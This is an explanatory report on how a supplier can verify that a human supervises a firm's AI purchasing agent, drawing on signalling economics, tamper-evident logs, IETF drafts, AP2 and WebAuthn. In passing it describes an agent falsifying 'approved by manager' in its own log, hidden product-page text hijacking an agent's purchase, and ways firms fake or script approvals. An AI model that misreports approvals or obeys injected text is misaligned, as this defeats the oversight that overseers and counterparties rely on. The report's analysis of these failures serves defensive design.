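Suppose a firm earns an extra $500 per deal through better terms if its supervision claim is believed, and nothing extra if it makes no claim. Real supervision costs $300 per deal in the manager's time. Faking it with a made-up name and a plausible approval email costs $50. A firm that supervises therefore keeps $200 per deal, while a firm that fakes keeps $450 minus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

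A firm that could supervise would earn 2 by doing so honestly, so an expected penalty of 2.5 removes the advantage of faking. Another firm may have nobody who understands valves, so supervision would cost it more than 5. Its best honest option is to make no claim, and deterring it from faking takes an expected penalty of 4.5. If an auditor examines only 2% of deals, the actual penalty has to be fifty times the expected penalty in each case.

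| | Firm that could supervise | Firm that can't supervise profitably |
|---|---|---|
| Best honest profit | 2 | 0 |
| Profit from faking, before penalties | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected penalty needed | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Penalty if an auditor checks 2% of deals | 125 | 225 |
| Penalty if an auditor checks 20% of deals | 12.5 | 22.5 |

(At exactly these amounts the firm is indifferent, so the real penalty would have to be slightly higher.)

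In dollars, the penalties at 2% are $12,500 and $22,500. The larger is 45 times what the false claim earned and more than half the price of a $40,000 order. In Spence's terms, a credible claim must cost a faker more than it costs an honest firm. Without a penalty, it costs the faker 0.5 and the honest firm 3. An expected penalty of 4.5 raises the faker's cost to 5, the full value of being believed.

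These figures assume an auditor who recognises every fake. If the auditor catches only half of them, the penalties must double. More frequent audits allow smaller penalties but cost more. If each audit costs 10, checking 2% of deals adds 0.2 per deal, while checking 20% adds 2, which is the honest firm's entire profit. Large penalties also make the auditor's mistakes expensive for honest firms. If the penalty is 225, 2% of deals are checked, and the auditor wrongly fails one in ten of the honest deals it checks, honest firms lose an average of 0.45 per deal.

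For some firms, the threat of losing a badge can replace a fine. If a firm could earn 2 per deal honestly and expects at least 63 more deals, a 2% chance of losing the badge is enough to deter it from faking supervision. The same threat doesn't deter a firm that can't supervise profitably, because that firm could never earn anything honestly from the badge, so it would fake supervision until somebody caught it.

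A firm can also spend less than real supervision costs without risking a fine. Suppose the manager clicks "approve" on every order without reading it, at a cost of 1. If the auditor checks only that a human approved each order, this firm passes every audit and keeps 4, twice what the attentive firm keeps. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would not change that, because the penalty deters only what the auditor can tell apart from real supervision.

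### An agent that can't concede

An agent can also claim that it is unable to do something. For example, it might tell the supplier that it can't go above $39,000, although the firm would pay $42,000. If the supplier could see that the limit is real and that nobody will raise it, the supplier would have to choose between $39,000 and no sale, and the firm would gain from its agent's lack of authority.

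*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces the idea of using a binding, publicly observable contract with a third party as a commitment back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960. According to *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), Schelling held that a commitment helps only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it.

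A supplier rarely sees the agent's instructions. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a hidden contract can still commit an agent, and found that under certain conditions it can't. The supplier can react only to the limit it *expects*, so tightening the real limit gains the firm nothing. The firm may also lose the deal if the supplier holds out for $41,000, a price the firm would rather pay than go without. The firm therefore does best with an agent that bargains as the firm itself would. Formally, hidden contracts then add no Nash equilibrium outcomes (outcomes in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's) beyond those the principals could reach by bargaining themselves.

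The conditions are that everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases, and a hidden contract may then commit the agent after all. For example, a human buyer may dislike risk or hard work, so the firm has to write a contract that deals with that. Its terms can make the buyer bargain differently from how the firm would, which commits the firm as a side effect.

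Katz's exceptions apply less to AI agents than to people, because software doesn't need a commission to work hard and has no income to protect. The negative result therefore fits AI agents better. For them, the closest equivalent to the exceptions is a limit that exists for an unrelated reason and that the firm can't easily lift. If a bank caps the agent's payment card at $39,000 to reduce fraud, a supplier that knows the bank's rule can believe in the limit without trusting the firm.

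Koçkesen and Ok are more hopeful about hidden contracts. In their example, one player can offer the other either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keep the rest. If the other player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose the responder instead hires an agent who is paid only for rejecting $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer can see the contract, it offers $5. If it can see only that there is an agent, it should still offer $5 as long as it thinks the chance of such a contract is at least four in five. Koçkesen and Ok argue that it should think so, because nobody would pay for an agent who bargains no better than they do.

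That inference is weak for AI agents. Firms use them because they are cheap and save time, so a supplier can infer almost nothing about how tough an agent's instructions are from a firm's decision to use one.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes cases where hidden delegation helps. Whether it helps depends on how likely the other side is to observe it, whether the parties may meet again, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, which AI agents mostly get. If both sides delegate, the theory predicts very little, because hidden contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself (*Unobservable contracts as precommitments*). Some of these outcomes are better for both players than what they would reach without delegates.

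### When the supplier can almost see the limit

Records, signatures and audits might let the supplier observe the agent's limits fairly well but not perfectly, and that may not be enough. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the observation can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose the supplier gets a report, correct 99% of the time, on whether the agent really has a $39,000 limit. Suppose the supplier is also certain that firms like this one always set the limit. If the report is "no limit", the supplier attributes it to the 1% error and sells at $39,000 anyway. The firm can therefore skip the limit and stay free to pay more, so the supplier had no good reason to be certain. If neither side randomises, the only stable outcome is the one where commitment has no effect.

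The published replies concern the restriction to equilibria "in which neither side randomises". Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium that involves some randomising and comes close to full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, similarly show that in games with more players, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives the addition of noise, except for unusual combinations of payoffs.

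In Huck and Müller's version, which has a 1% error rate, the first mover in this equilibrium commits 99% of the time. A second mover who receives the "not committed" signal still gives way about half the time. The first mover's average payoff is about 4.78, compared with 4.80 under perfect observation and 3.20 without commitment.

Huck and Müller also tested the theory on students in Berlin, with twenty pairs in each condition and a new partner in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, the number of first movers who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. This is good evidence against the strict reading of Bagwell's result. But the players knew the exact error rate and learned after each round what their partner had actually done, and a supplier can't count on either.

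Checking also takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of looking removes the value of commitment, because nobody pays to confirm what they already believe. Pelosse (2024) finds in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that commitment can keep its full value if the second mover chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal, at least in contests and with some randomising. These results leave open how much harm a small checking cost does, but they give firms a reason to make verification nearly free for the supplier.

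*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people choosing an AI to act for them in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. One AI can only cooperate, and the other leaves the choice open. Anyone adopts the constrained AI only if enough people are willing to cooperate when they expect the other side to. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, such people must make up more than a sixth of the population. If people can see each other's AI only half the time, the threshold doubles to a third. If the constraint is always visible but fails one time in ten, the threshold falls slightly, to about 15.5%, because the other side still responds to the constraint while the constrained AI's user occasionally gets to cheat.

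By analogy, an approval gate that occasionally fails can reassure a supplier much more than a perfect gate the supplier can't see, provided the supplier can see the imperfect gate and knows that it rarely fails. Ao and Wu note that under the Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard, agents publish a card with details such as their provider, version and capabilities, but that the card does not certify how the agent's behaviour is constrained.

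If the model's players can also refuse to deal, in one equilibrium everyone adopts the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. A supplier with plenty of other buyers could try something similar by refusing orders from agents without a visible gate, but in other equilibria of the model, refusal doesn't prevent exploitation.

All of these models of noisy observation treat the first mover's choice as fixed once made. Koçkesen and Ok likewise assume that the principal and its agent can't renegotiate after play begins, and they limit their conclusion to settings where renegotiation is costly or restricted. This assumption fits AI agents badly. A supplier could confirm at 10:00, with no noise, that every order needs a manager's approval, but the firm could delete that requirement at 10:05 and the agent could place an unapproved order at 10:10. A firm can also secretly change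 a human negotiator's instructions by phone, but the negotiator would know about the call and might object or testify about it later. The firm can also run several copies of an AI agent with different limits and keep whichever deal it likes best.

Irreversibility is therefore the harder of Schelling's two conditions for an AI agent to meet. The firm would have to place the limit with someone else, such as a bank or a marketplace, so that it couldn't change the limit alone while the deal was open. The supplier would also need evidence that the limit was still in force when the order went through.

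## Can activity records show that a human was in control?

A supplier may be unable to confirm in advance that a manager will approve an agent's orders, but it might still check afterwards whether a manager approved a particular order. Arms control research offers an unusually detailed plan for such a check. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked how inspectors could establish that a person, not a computer, had decided to fire a remotely operated weapon.

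An armed drone that waits for a human command can look exactly like one that picks its own targets, and changing one into the other may take only new software. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and they expect states to reject software inspections as too intrusive. Gubrud (2014) adds in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-documented software can be hard to interpret, and that a state might deliberately obscure it. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that a state could also pass an inspection and upload a different version soon afterwards. The supplier faces the same problem with an approval gate that the firm can switch off at 10:05.

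Their answer is to verify something narrower, namely that a human controlled each particular attack.

### The glass box

The scheme has five steps.

1. *The control station records the attack.* The recording includes the video and other data on the operator's screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands that the console received, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander. These two people might carry their codes on physical keys, without which the weapon won't work.
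2. *The state keeps the recording, and a "glass box" keeps its hash.* The hash covers the period just before and during the commands to select the target and fire. The box stores it with the time of the firing command. Unlike a black box, it has hardware and software that everyone knows and can examine.
3. *The weapon keeps a matching record.* A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The box at the console also sends over its hash and time stamp. If they arrive, the weapon was in contact with that console.
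4. *Inspectors collect the hashes.* Staff of a treaty organisation visit periodically, download the contents of the boxes, and check that the boxes work and that the state has installed them properly. Someone who stole the collection would learn nothing about the attacks.
5. *If an attack comes into question, the state hands over the recording.* The inspectors check it against the stored hash and compare the two times. If the weapon fired before the console issued a command, that command can't have caused the shot.

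Altmann expects the handover to come months after the attack, once the recording no longer has military value, but probably not much more than a year after. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or respond to suspicious signs, such as a reaction too fast for a human. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining downed drones as well. A drone with no apparent means of receiving remote commands would be strong evidence against a state whose recordings showed a person in control, and the state would not have supplied that evidence itself.

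The scheme can't show that a weapon is unable to fire by itself. A state could produce flawless recordings of 500 attacks and still keep an autonomous mode in reserve for the next war. Similarly, a supplier might establish that a manager approved Tuesday's order but still not know for certain whether anyone approved Wednesday's.

Gubrud and Altmann wrote that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, although a state can create hard-to-forge evidence of the command. They described their design as initial thinking, and eleven years later Altmann wrote that the boxes still needed testing and that the ways states might cheat still needed systematic study.

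The time check also has a gap, because a computer could choose the target, prompt an operator to press a button and fire a second later, and the two times would still be in the right order. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann require the commander to hold fire unless they know enough to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. Since the recording includes the operator's screen, an inspector could later check whether that information was there, which a log containing only the word "approved" would not allow.

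### A glass box for the purchasing agent

Most parts of the scheme have a counterpart in the $40,000 valve order.

| Weapon | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Video of the operator's screen | A copy of the approval page as the manager saw it |
| Camera on the operator's hands | The manager's login and click |
| Physical key that the weapon requires | A phone or security key that the manager needs to approve an order |
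| Glass box at the control station | Software that sends the hash of the approval record to an outsider |
| Glass box on the weapon | The supplier's own record of when the order arrived |
| Treaty inspector | An arbitrator who sees the full record if there is a dispute |

Suppose the manager approves the order at 10:41. The firm's software saves the approval page, the login and the click, computes a hash of them, and sends the hash to the supplier. The order arrives at 10:42. In March the two sides disagree about the quantity, and the firm shows the saved record to an arbitrator. If its hash matches the one the supplier received, the arbitrator knows that this record existed before the order arrived.

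The supplier has an advantage over the treaty inspectors because it receives the order itself and times it by its own clock. It therefore doesn't need a device on the firm's premises for that half of the comparison.

The firm's details also stay private until the dispute, because the supplier can't read the manager's name or working hours from the hash it holds. However, unlike a video, an approval record may have only a few hundred plausible versions, so the supplier could compute the hash of each until one matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before computing the hash.

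The inspection visits are harder to reproduce. A state might accept them to refute false accusations and encourage other states to comply, but no firm will let every supplier inspect its computers, or film its manager's hands, for a $40,000 order. Without the camera and the visits, the supplier has to trust the firm's own software to record the approval accurately.

### Chained logs and outside registers

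Sending a separate hash to every supplier also means that nobody can see the whole record. A firm might prefer to keep one log of everything its agent does, but it could then rewrite that log.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, specifies a way to make rewriting detectable. Every entry has a number and a "chain hash", which software computes from four things:

chain hash = H(hash of this entry's content, previous entry's chain hash, time of the action, agent's identifier)

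Here H is a standard hash function, SHA-256. Suppose entry 42 records an order that nobody approved, and the firm later changes it to "approved by manager". The chain hash of entry 42 changes, so entry 43 and every entry after it no longer match. If the firm deletes entry 42 instead, it leaves a gap in the numbers. Renumbering the later entries wouldn't hide the deletion, because entry 43 still depends on the chain hash of the missing entry.

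However, a firm with the only copy could alter an entry and recompute every later hash in moments. The chain is useful when an outsider already holds part of it. If an independent register received the chain hash of entry 60 in January, the firm can't alter any of the first 60 entries in March without creating a mismatch with the register's copy.

The register also makes it harder to backdate an entry, because it records when it admitted the entry. Emirdag's rules require the firm to submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it, but the firm supplies the capture time. If the agent places an unapproved order at 10:42, the firm could invent an approval at 10:44, date it 10:40 and submit it. The register would admit the record because it falls within the limit, but would give it an admission time of 10:44. The supplier should therefore compare the order's arrival time with the register's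 admission time rather than the firm's capture time. Better still, it could refuse the order until it has the register's receipt.

Anyone can check the chain without reading the entries. Before signing a record, a firm can also replace a sensitive detail with a hash of the original, so it can later prove what the detail was. But Emirdag warns that the agent's identifier and the times and numbers of its entries remain visible to anyone with access to the chain. A competitor with that access could estimate how often the firm buys.

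All of this depends on the register being independent of the firm. Emirdag considers the protection void if the same organisation runs the agent and keeps the register. If the firm and the register collude, they can invent, suppress or change records, and anyone who relies only on that register's receipts cannot detect it. The draft calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system".

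### What the 2026 drafts specify

Emirdag's design is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes a "growing family" of drafts that define signed receipts for agents' actions. Four other drafts are relevant to supervision: *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) and *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026).

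| Draft | What goes on record | Date of version | Stated expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | An agent's messages, use of tools, available reasoning and system events | February 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Emirdag | Each consequential action, such as a payment or contract | April 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Nelson | The limits that a user signs before the agent starts | June 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
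| Mih | A request from one organisation's agent and the other organisation's response | July 2026 | 20 January 2027 |
| Schrock | An approver's signature on one exact action | August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |

All five are individual drafts, not IETF standards. A draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, and the first two had passed their stated expiry dates by December 2026. The IETF's status pages list no publication stream for the drafts by Emirdag (last updated in April) and Schrock (last updated in August), so neither was on a formal path to publication. The IETF did publish SCITT, a general architecture for registering signed statements, as RFC 9943 in June 2026, but the architecture leaves its users to define what each statement means.

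Mih's draft fits the valve order best, since one of its scenarios is a purchasing agent dealing with another firm's agent. It addresses "my-log-versus-your-log" disputes. The buyer signs a time-limited request that names the supplier and states the terms. The supplier checks the request against a fixed list of conditions, then signs a response giving the result for each one and stating whether it carried out the order, refused it or passed it to a human. Each side then acknowledges the other's statement, which confirms receipt but not agreement.

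Such a record would give the supplier strong evidence for an invoice, because the buyer couldn't later claim to have ordered 100 valves when it had ordered 1,000. But the record would provide hardly any evidence about supervision. The signatures bind the two organisations, and the buyer's signature doesn't show whether its manager saw the request.

Emirdag's required fields have a similar gap, since none of them names a human approver. They include the agent, the firm running it, the time, and hashes of the agent's input and output. The fields for the principal, the chain of delegation and the principal's intent are optional. An auditor can therefore verify that a record is intact, correctly signed and in its proper place in the chain of records even if it contains nothing about a human.

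Emirdag also makes the more basic point that the evidence concerns what someone recorded and whether the record has changed, not whether the recorded action was correct or lawful. Birkholz and colleagues likewise say a valid signature identifies who produced a record but doesn't guarantee its contents are true.

### How the records can fail

If the agent treats an unanswered request as a yes and writes "approved by manager" in the log, the hash, the chain and the register will all protect that false entry. Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can detect changes made before the signature, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format therefore identifies the recording tool separately from the agent. For purchasing, the approval gate should write the approval record, and the agent should be unable to edit it. This would catch many cases where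 an agent misreports an approval and nobody at the firm lied, but it would not stop a dishonest firm, because the firm also controls the gate.

A firm can also leave actions out of the log. Numbering the entries exposes deletions but not orders that were never logged. In Emirdag's design each agent identifier has its own chain, so a firm could place its unsupervised orders under a second identifier and leave no gaps in the first chain. A supplier can protect itself by refusing any order that arrives without a receipt. Schrock's *Authorization Receipts* similarly treats the lack of a valid receipt as evidence that somebody bypassed the control, if a policy requires approval for the action. But the supplier can't see the firm's orders to other companies, so it can't use the log to confirm a claim about *every* order.

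Staged approvals are harder to catch. An employee might click "approve" whenever the agent asks, or a script might do the clicking. In the weapons scheme, the state has to fix its recording around the time of the attack, before it knows which attacks the inspectors will ask about. To fake human control, it would need a convincing film of a screen and a pair of hands for every attack. A purchasing firm would need only a page image, a login and a click, and software could produce thousands of those a day. A register that fixes the record early therefore hinders a cheating firm much less than a cheating state.

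The approver may also be tricked into approving one action while believing it to be another, which Schrock calls the "gravest risk" in the protocol. For example, the screen might display 100 valves while the data that the manager signs contain 1,000. The draft requires the signing software to build its display from the exact data that the person will sign. Above a threshold that the organisation sets, it also requires a second display from a source that the operator of the approval service doesn't control. Schrock concedes that the cryptography can't detect a compromised screen.

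Finally, a firm could write two records of the same order, one in which the manager reviewed it and one in which software approved it, register both hashes, and later disclose whichever record suited it. Nobody could detect the conflict from the register, because hashes don't reveal the records' contents. The supplier can prevent this by requiring a single hash for each order before accepting it, which ties the firm to one version.

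A dishonest register could show different histories to different people. Schrock recommends that independent witnesses check and sign the state of the register, and that operators compare the versions they have received. Two conflicting versions signed by the register would expose the deception. But agreement between versions wouldn't prove that they were complete or up to date.

### Which approval covers which order?

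Even an honest, complete log may not connect an approval to an order. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs can't, in general, establish which actions an agent took under which *delegation*. They use the term to mean a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two jobs on the same morning. The manager has approved a purchase of valves, and the finance director has told the agent to restock packaging. The log contains six actions, including a $40,000 order described only by a product code. It records the agent, tool, time and result for each action, but not the job. Each action could belong to either job, so if each job includes at least one action, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments. All 62 would produce the same log, so nobody can tell from the log alone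 which is right.

The general proof works the same way. Take any log with at least two actions and no information about delegations, and divide the actions between two delegations in two different ways. The log is identical in both cases. Mishra and Sharad also allow the log to contain *traces*, which are records of which step triggered which. These don't settle the matter, since one delegation can cover steps with no causal connection, and connected steps can fall under different delegations. (The paper's own six-action example doesn't illustrate this, because its two supposedly different groupings, by trace and by tool, contain the same actions. The proof doesn't depend on the example.)

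The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the log omits the delegation. It rules out certainty about which delegation an action belonged to, but a good guess is still possible, and would be easy if the agent had only one job all morning. Mishra and Sharad's simulations suggest that guessing gets much harder when agents are busy. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when the agent worked on unconnected subtasks in parallel, and 4% when it often retried failed steps. Grouping by time recovered a median of 100%, but this measure doesn't penalise a method for including actions from other delegations.

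This should worry the supplier because a firm could mislead it with true records. For example, the firm could produce a real approval from 10:40 and a real order from 10:42, even though the manager had approved a different purchase.

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the connection when the agent acts. A software gateway sits between the agent and its tools and attaches a delegation identifier to every action. If the agent passes work to another agent, the gateway links the new delegation to the original one. If it can't find a delegation, it marks the action as unbound. The gateway has to issue the identifiers itself and tie them to a logged-in user, because a compromised component could otherwise attribute its actions to a harmless job. In a small test, this added 247 bytes per action and less than 0.3 milliseconds in 95% of cases, though they expect more overhead at full scale.

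The gateway can't record actions that bypass it. It also assigns an action to a delegation whether or not the user wanted it. If hidden text on a product page tricked the agent into buying from a fraudulent shop, the log would correctly place the purchase under the manager's authority.

A delegation identifier therefore helps to show that an order fell under somebody's grant of authority, but that grant may be a standing limit set in January. A supplier that wants evidence that the manager approved this $40,000 order needs an approval record containing a hash of the order. It also needs some reason to believe that the manager, not the agent, created that record.

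## What can signatures and secure hardware prove?

To find out whether a manager or an agent approved an order, a supplier can start by checking whose key signed it. The payments industry has built this check into the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 adds "Human Not Present" payments, which an agent makes under instructions its user approved earlier. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, is taking over the protocol. The protocol's documentation still described version 0.2 in late August 2026.

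A merchant learns much less from an ordinary login. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the agent buys one anyway, the shop may see a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, but it cannot see the instruction. AP2 instead uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

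### Human present and human not present

AP2 mostly serves consumers who pay by card, but the $40,000 valve order could follow the same steps. Each purchase needs two mandates. The *checkout mandate* shows the supplier what the agent may buy, and the *payment mandate* shows the payment companies what it may pay. Either can be *closed*, which means it covers one exact purchase, or *open*, which means it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

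The manager approves mandates on a *trusted surface*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines this as an interface that the parties trust to get the user's informed consent before it creates a signed mandate. The interface must run on deterministic software, without a language model.

If the manager is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart with the supplier, and the supplier signs the contents and price.
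2. The agent drafts two closed mandates, each containing a hash of the signed cart.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the manager, who authenticates, perhaps with a fingerprint. It then signs both.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
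5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks the signature and compares the hash with its own latest version of the cart, and its payment processor checks that the token covers that cart.
6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

If the manager will be away, they approve open mandates in advance. These might allow 100 valves from either of two suppliers for at most $42,000. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other software can use them. On Thursday the agent finds a cart that fits, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and sends the supplier the open and closed checkout mandates together.

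| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager sees | The final cart and price | Limits on a future purchase |
| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody; there are none | The trusted surface, for the manager |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, for the manager | The agent |
| What the supplier checks | The signature, and that the hash matches its cart | Both signatures, the hash, and that the cart is within the limits |
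| What the credential provider and network check | The signature on the payment mandate | Both signatures, and that the payment is within the limits |
| What this shows about supervision | A human approved this order, if the signature is what it seems | A human authorised this kind of order, if the signature is what it seems |

"Human present" describes only the moment of signing. A manager may approve an order and go home a minute later, and the supplier can't tell from the mandate whether anybody can still stop the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends that agents notify their users and let them manage active mandates, but the supplier can't see whether the firm's agent does so.

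A human-not-present mandate may also be old. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry date that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandate in its worked example lasts an hour. But the creation and expiry times are optional fields, and a payment mandate can allow repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year. One approval in January could therefore cover an order in December. A supplier that cares how recently a human approved the mandate should require the creation time.

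The limits can catch some of the mistakes that a manager would catch. If the open mandate allows 100 valves and the agent orders 1,000, the supplier's software will reject the order. However, the agent also drafts the mandate. If it confused boxes with single valves when drafting, the limit will be 1,000, and only a manager who reads the mandate carefully will notice.

AP2 is less useful for testing a claim like "I can't go above $39,000". The price ceiling belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies rather than the supplier. This protects the firm from a supplier that would otherwise charge the maximum, but it also prevents an honest agent from proving its limit with the checkout mandate.

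If the supplier can't tell whether an order meets the manager's limits, it can still return an error and bring the manager back to approve the final cart, which turns a human-not-present purchase into a human-present one. For a $40,000 order of custom parts, this check may be worth the delay.

### Who vouches for the signature

A "human present" claim can rest on two kinds of evidence. In AP2's User Credential model, an outside issuer that the supplier trusts, perhaps a bank, gives the user a credential and vouches that the trusted surface creates mandates only after the user consents. In the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate with its own key. The trusted surface can then be another part of the agent's app, though the provider must stop the agent from reaching the key.

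A supplier in the second case relies on the provider's word that a human approved the cart. That may be reasonable if the provider is a large company with many customers and a reputation to lose. But if the purchasing firm built its own agent, the firm is the provider, and the mandate is little better evidence than a signed letter in which the firm states that its manager approved the cart.

AP2 leaves out the case where one shopping agent passes a mandate to another. The specification says only that this is conceptually possible and outside its scope, without giving a reason. One difficulty is easy to see, though. An open mandate names one agent's key, so if the purchasing agent hires a specialist valve-buying agent, the specialist can't use the mandate directly. The first agent would have to issue a further mandate, and the supplier would need rules about which powers it could pass on and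 how many times. Each handover would also put the manager's approval one step further from the order. (None of this prevents the firm's agent from buying from a supplier's agent, which AP2 does support.)

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says the two systems are complementary, with AP2 defining how the parties communicate a user's authorisation and Verifiable Intent defining how they prove it.

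The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), has up to three layers of signatures.

| Layer | Who signs | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, immediate mode | The user's device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
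| 2, autonomous mode | The user's device | Limits, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final cart and payment | About 5 minutes |

The immediate and autonomous modes closely match AP2's two cases. The main difference is that Verifiable Intent always calls for a signature from the user's own device key, while AP2 also accepts one from the agent's provider. An immediate-mode approval is therefore better evidence than a provider's assurance, and it is also more recent because it lasts only 15 minutes. However, the specification doesn't cover how the parties create and store keys, so the supplier still has to ask whether the "device" is the manager's phone or a server.

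The software can check the amount and the payee, but it doesn't enforce descriptive details such as brand, colour and size, which it treats as background information. If "brass" appears only in a description, an agent could buy steel valves and still pass every automatic check.

Mastercard has described the system as proving more than its specification does. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes that for purchases with a human in the loop, the system confirms that "the consumer was present, approved the shopping cart, and authorized the transaction". Under the specification, the system is meant to provide evidence only that an agent acted within the scope its user delegated. A signature can support the claim that the user authorised the purchase, but whether it shows the user was present depends on what the device required before signing.

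Other efforts also focus on authority. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. It would let the companies in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Fortune reports that the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would have the federal standards agency identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent.

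### What a touch or a fingerprint adds

The technology behind passkeys and security keys offers more direct evidence of presence. It follows a web standard called WebAuthn, whose latest version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became a full recommendation in August. To log somebody in, a website sends a random number to the person's phone or security key, which signs it together with a few facts about what just happened. Two of these facts are yes-or-no flags:

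- *User present* means that somebody made a physical gesture, such as touching the device.
- *User verified* means that the device also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face.

The first flag can't distinguish the manager from a passing colleague. The second can, unless the colleague knows the PIN or has enrolled their own fingerprint. Both flags apply only to the moment of signing.

An earlier draft, W3C (2025), describes the signed response as proving "the presence and consent of the user who registered" the key. That is reasonable for logging in, where the person consents to enter a website, but too strong for a purchase, because a passkey prompt normally names the website and not the order. A manager could approve an order while thinking they were signing in, so the trusted surface has to display the order itself.

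The flags are also only as reliable as the device that sets them. A program can imitate a security key and set both flags to "yes", and developers use such virtual devices to test websites. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2023) describes the remedy, called attestation, in which a device proves its properties. For example, the manufacturer's signature can show that a key belongs to a particular model of security key. But many passkeys that sync between a person's phone and laptop lack this proof.

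Even a genuine security key leaves some room for automation. With many models the user types the PIN on the computer, so software that knows the PIN can supply it. Only the touch requires a physical action, and a small motor can press the button.

A supplier can see the flags only if the manager registers a key with the supplier or the firm passes on a response meant for the firm's own system, because each WebAuthn key works with only one website or service. The mandates in AP2 version 0.2 have no required field for the flags, and AP2's documentation mentions passkeys only as one of several possible ways to establish trust in future.

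Registering the manager's key would be worthwhile for a regular customer, because the supplier could then ask for a new signature at any time. IETF's *P2P Presence Verification* (2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes this for people who have exchanged keys in person. The software signs ordinary messages without interrupting them, but either person can demand a fresh signature that requires the other to unlock their device. A supplier could combine a random number with the current offer at 10:41 and ask the manager to sign the result. A valid reply would show that somebody unlocked that device after 10:41. Signing takes an available manager a few seconds, while a firm with no manager could produce the signature only by handing the device to someone else.

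### A unique human behind the agent

Another kind of credential shows that a real person is behind an agent, without showing who. World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, gives people a "World ID" meant to prove that each holder is a unique human. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that holders can now delegate this ID to their agents through AgentKit. In PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*, an engineer at Coinbase, whose payment protocol AgentKit uses, says the benefit is that platforms can verify "a real human behind the wallet".

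According to Blockchain News, when one person delegates to many agents, a website can see that they all trace back to the same human and can limit them as a group. A shop could use this to limit each customer to two concert tickets.

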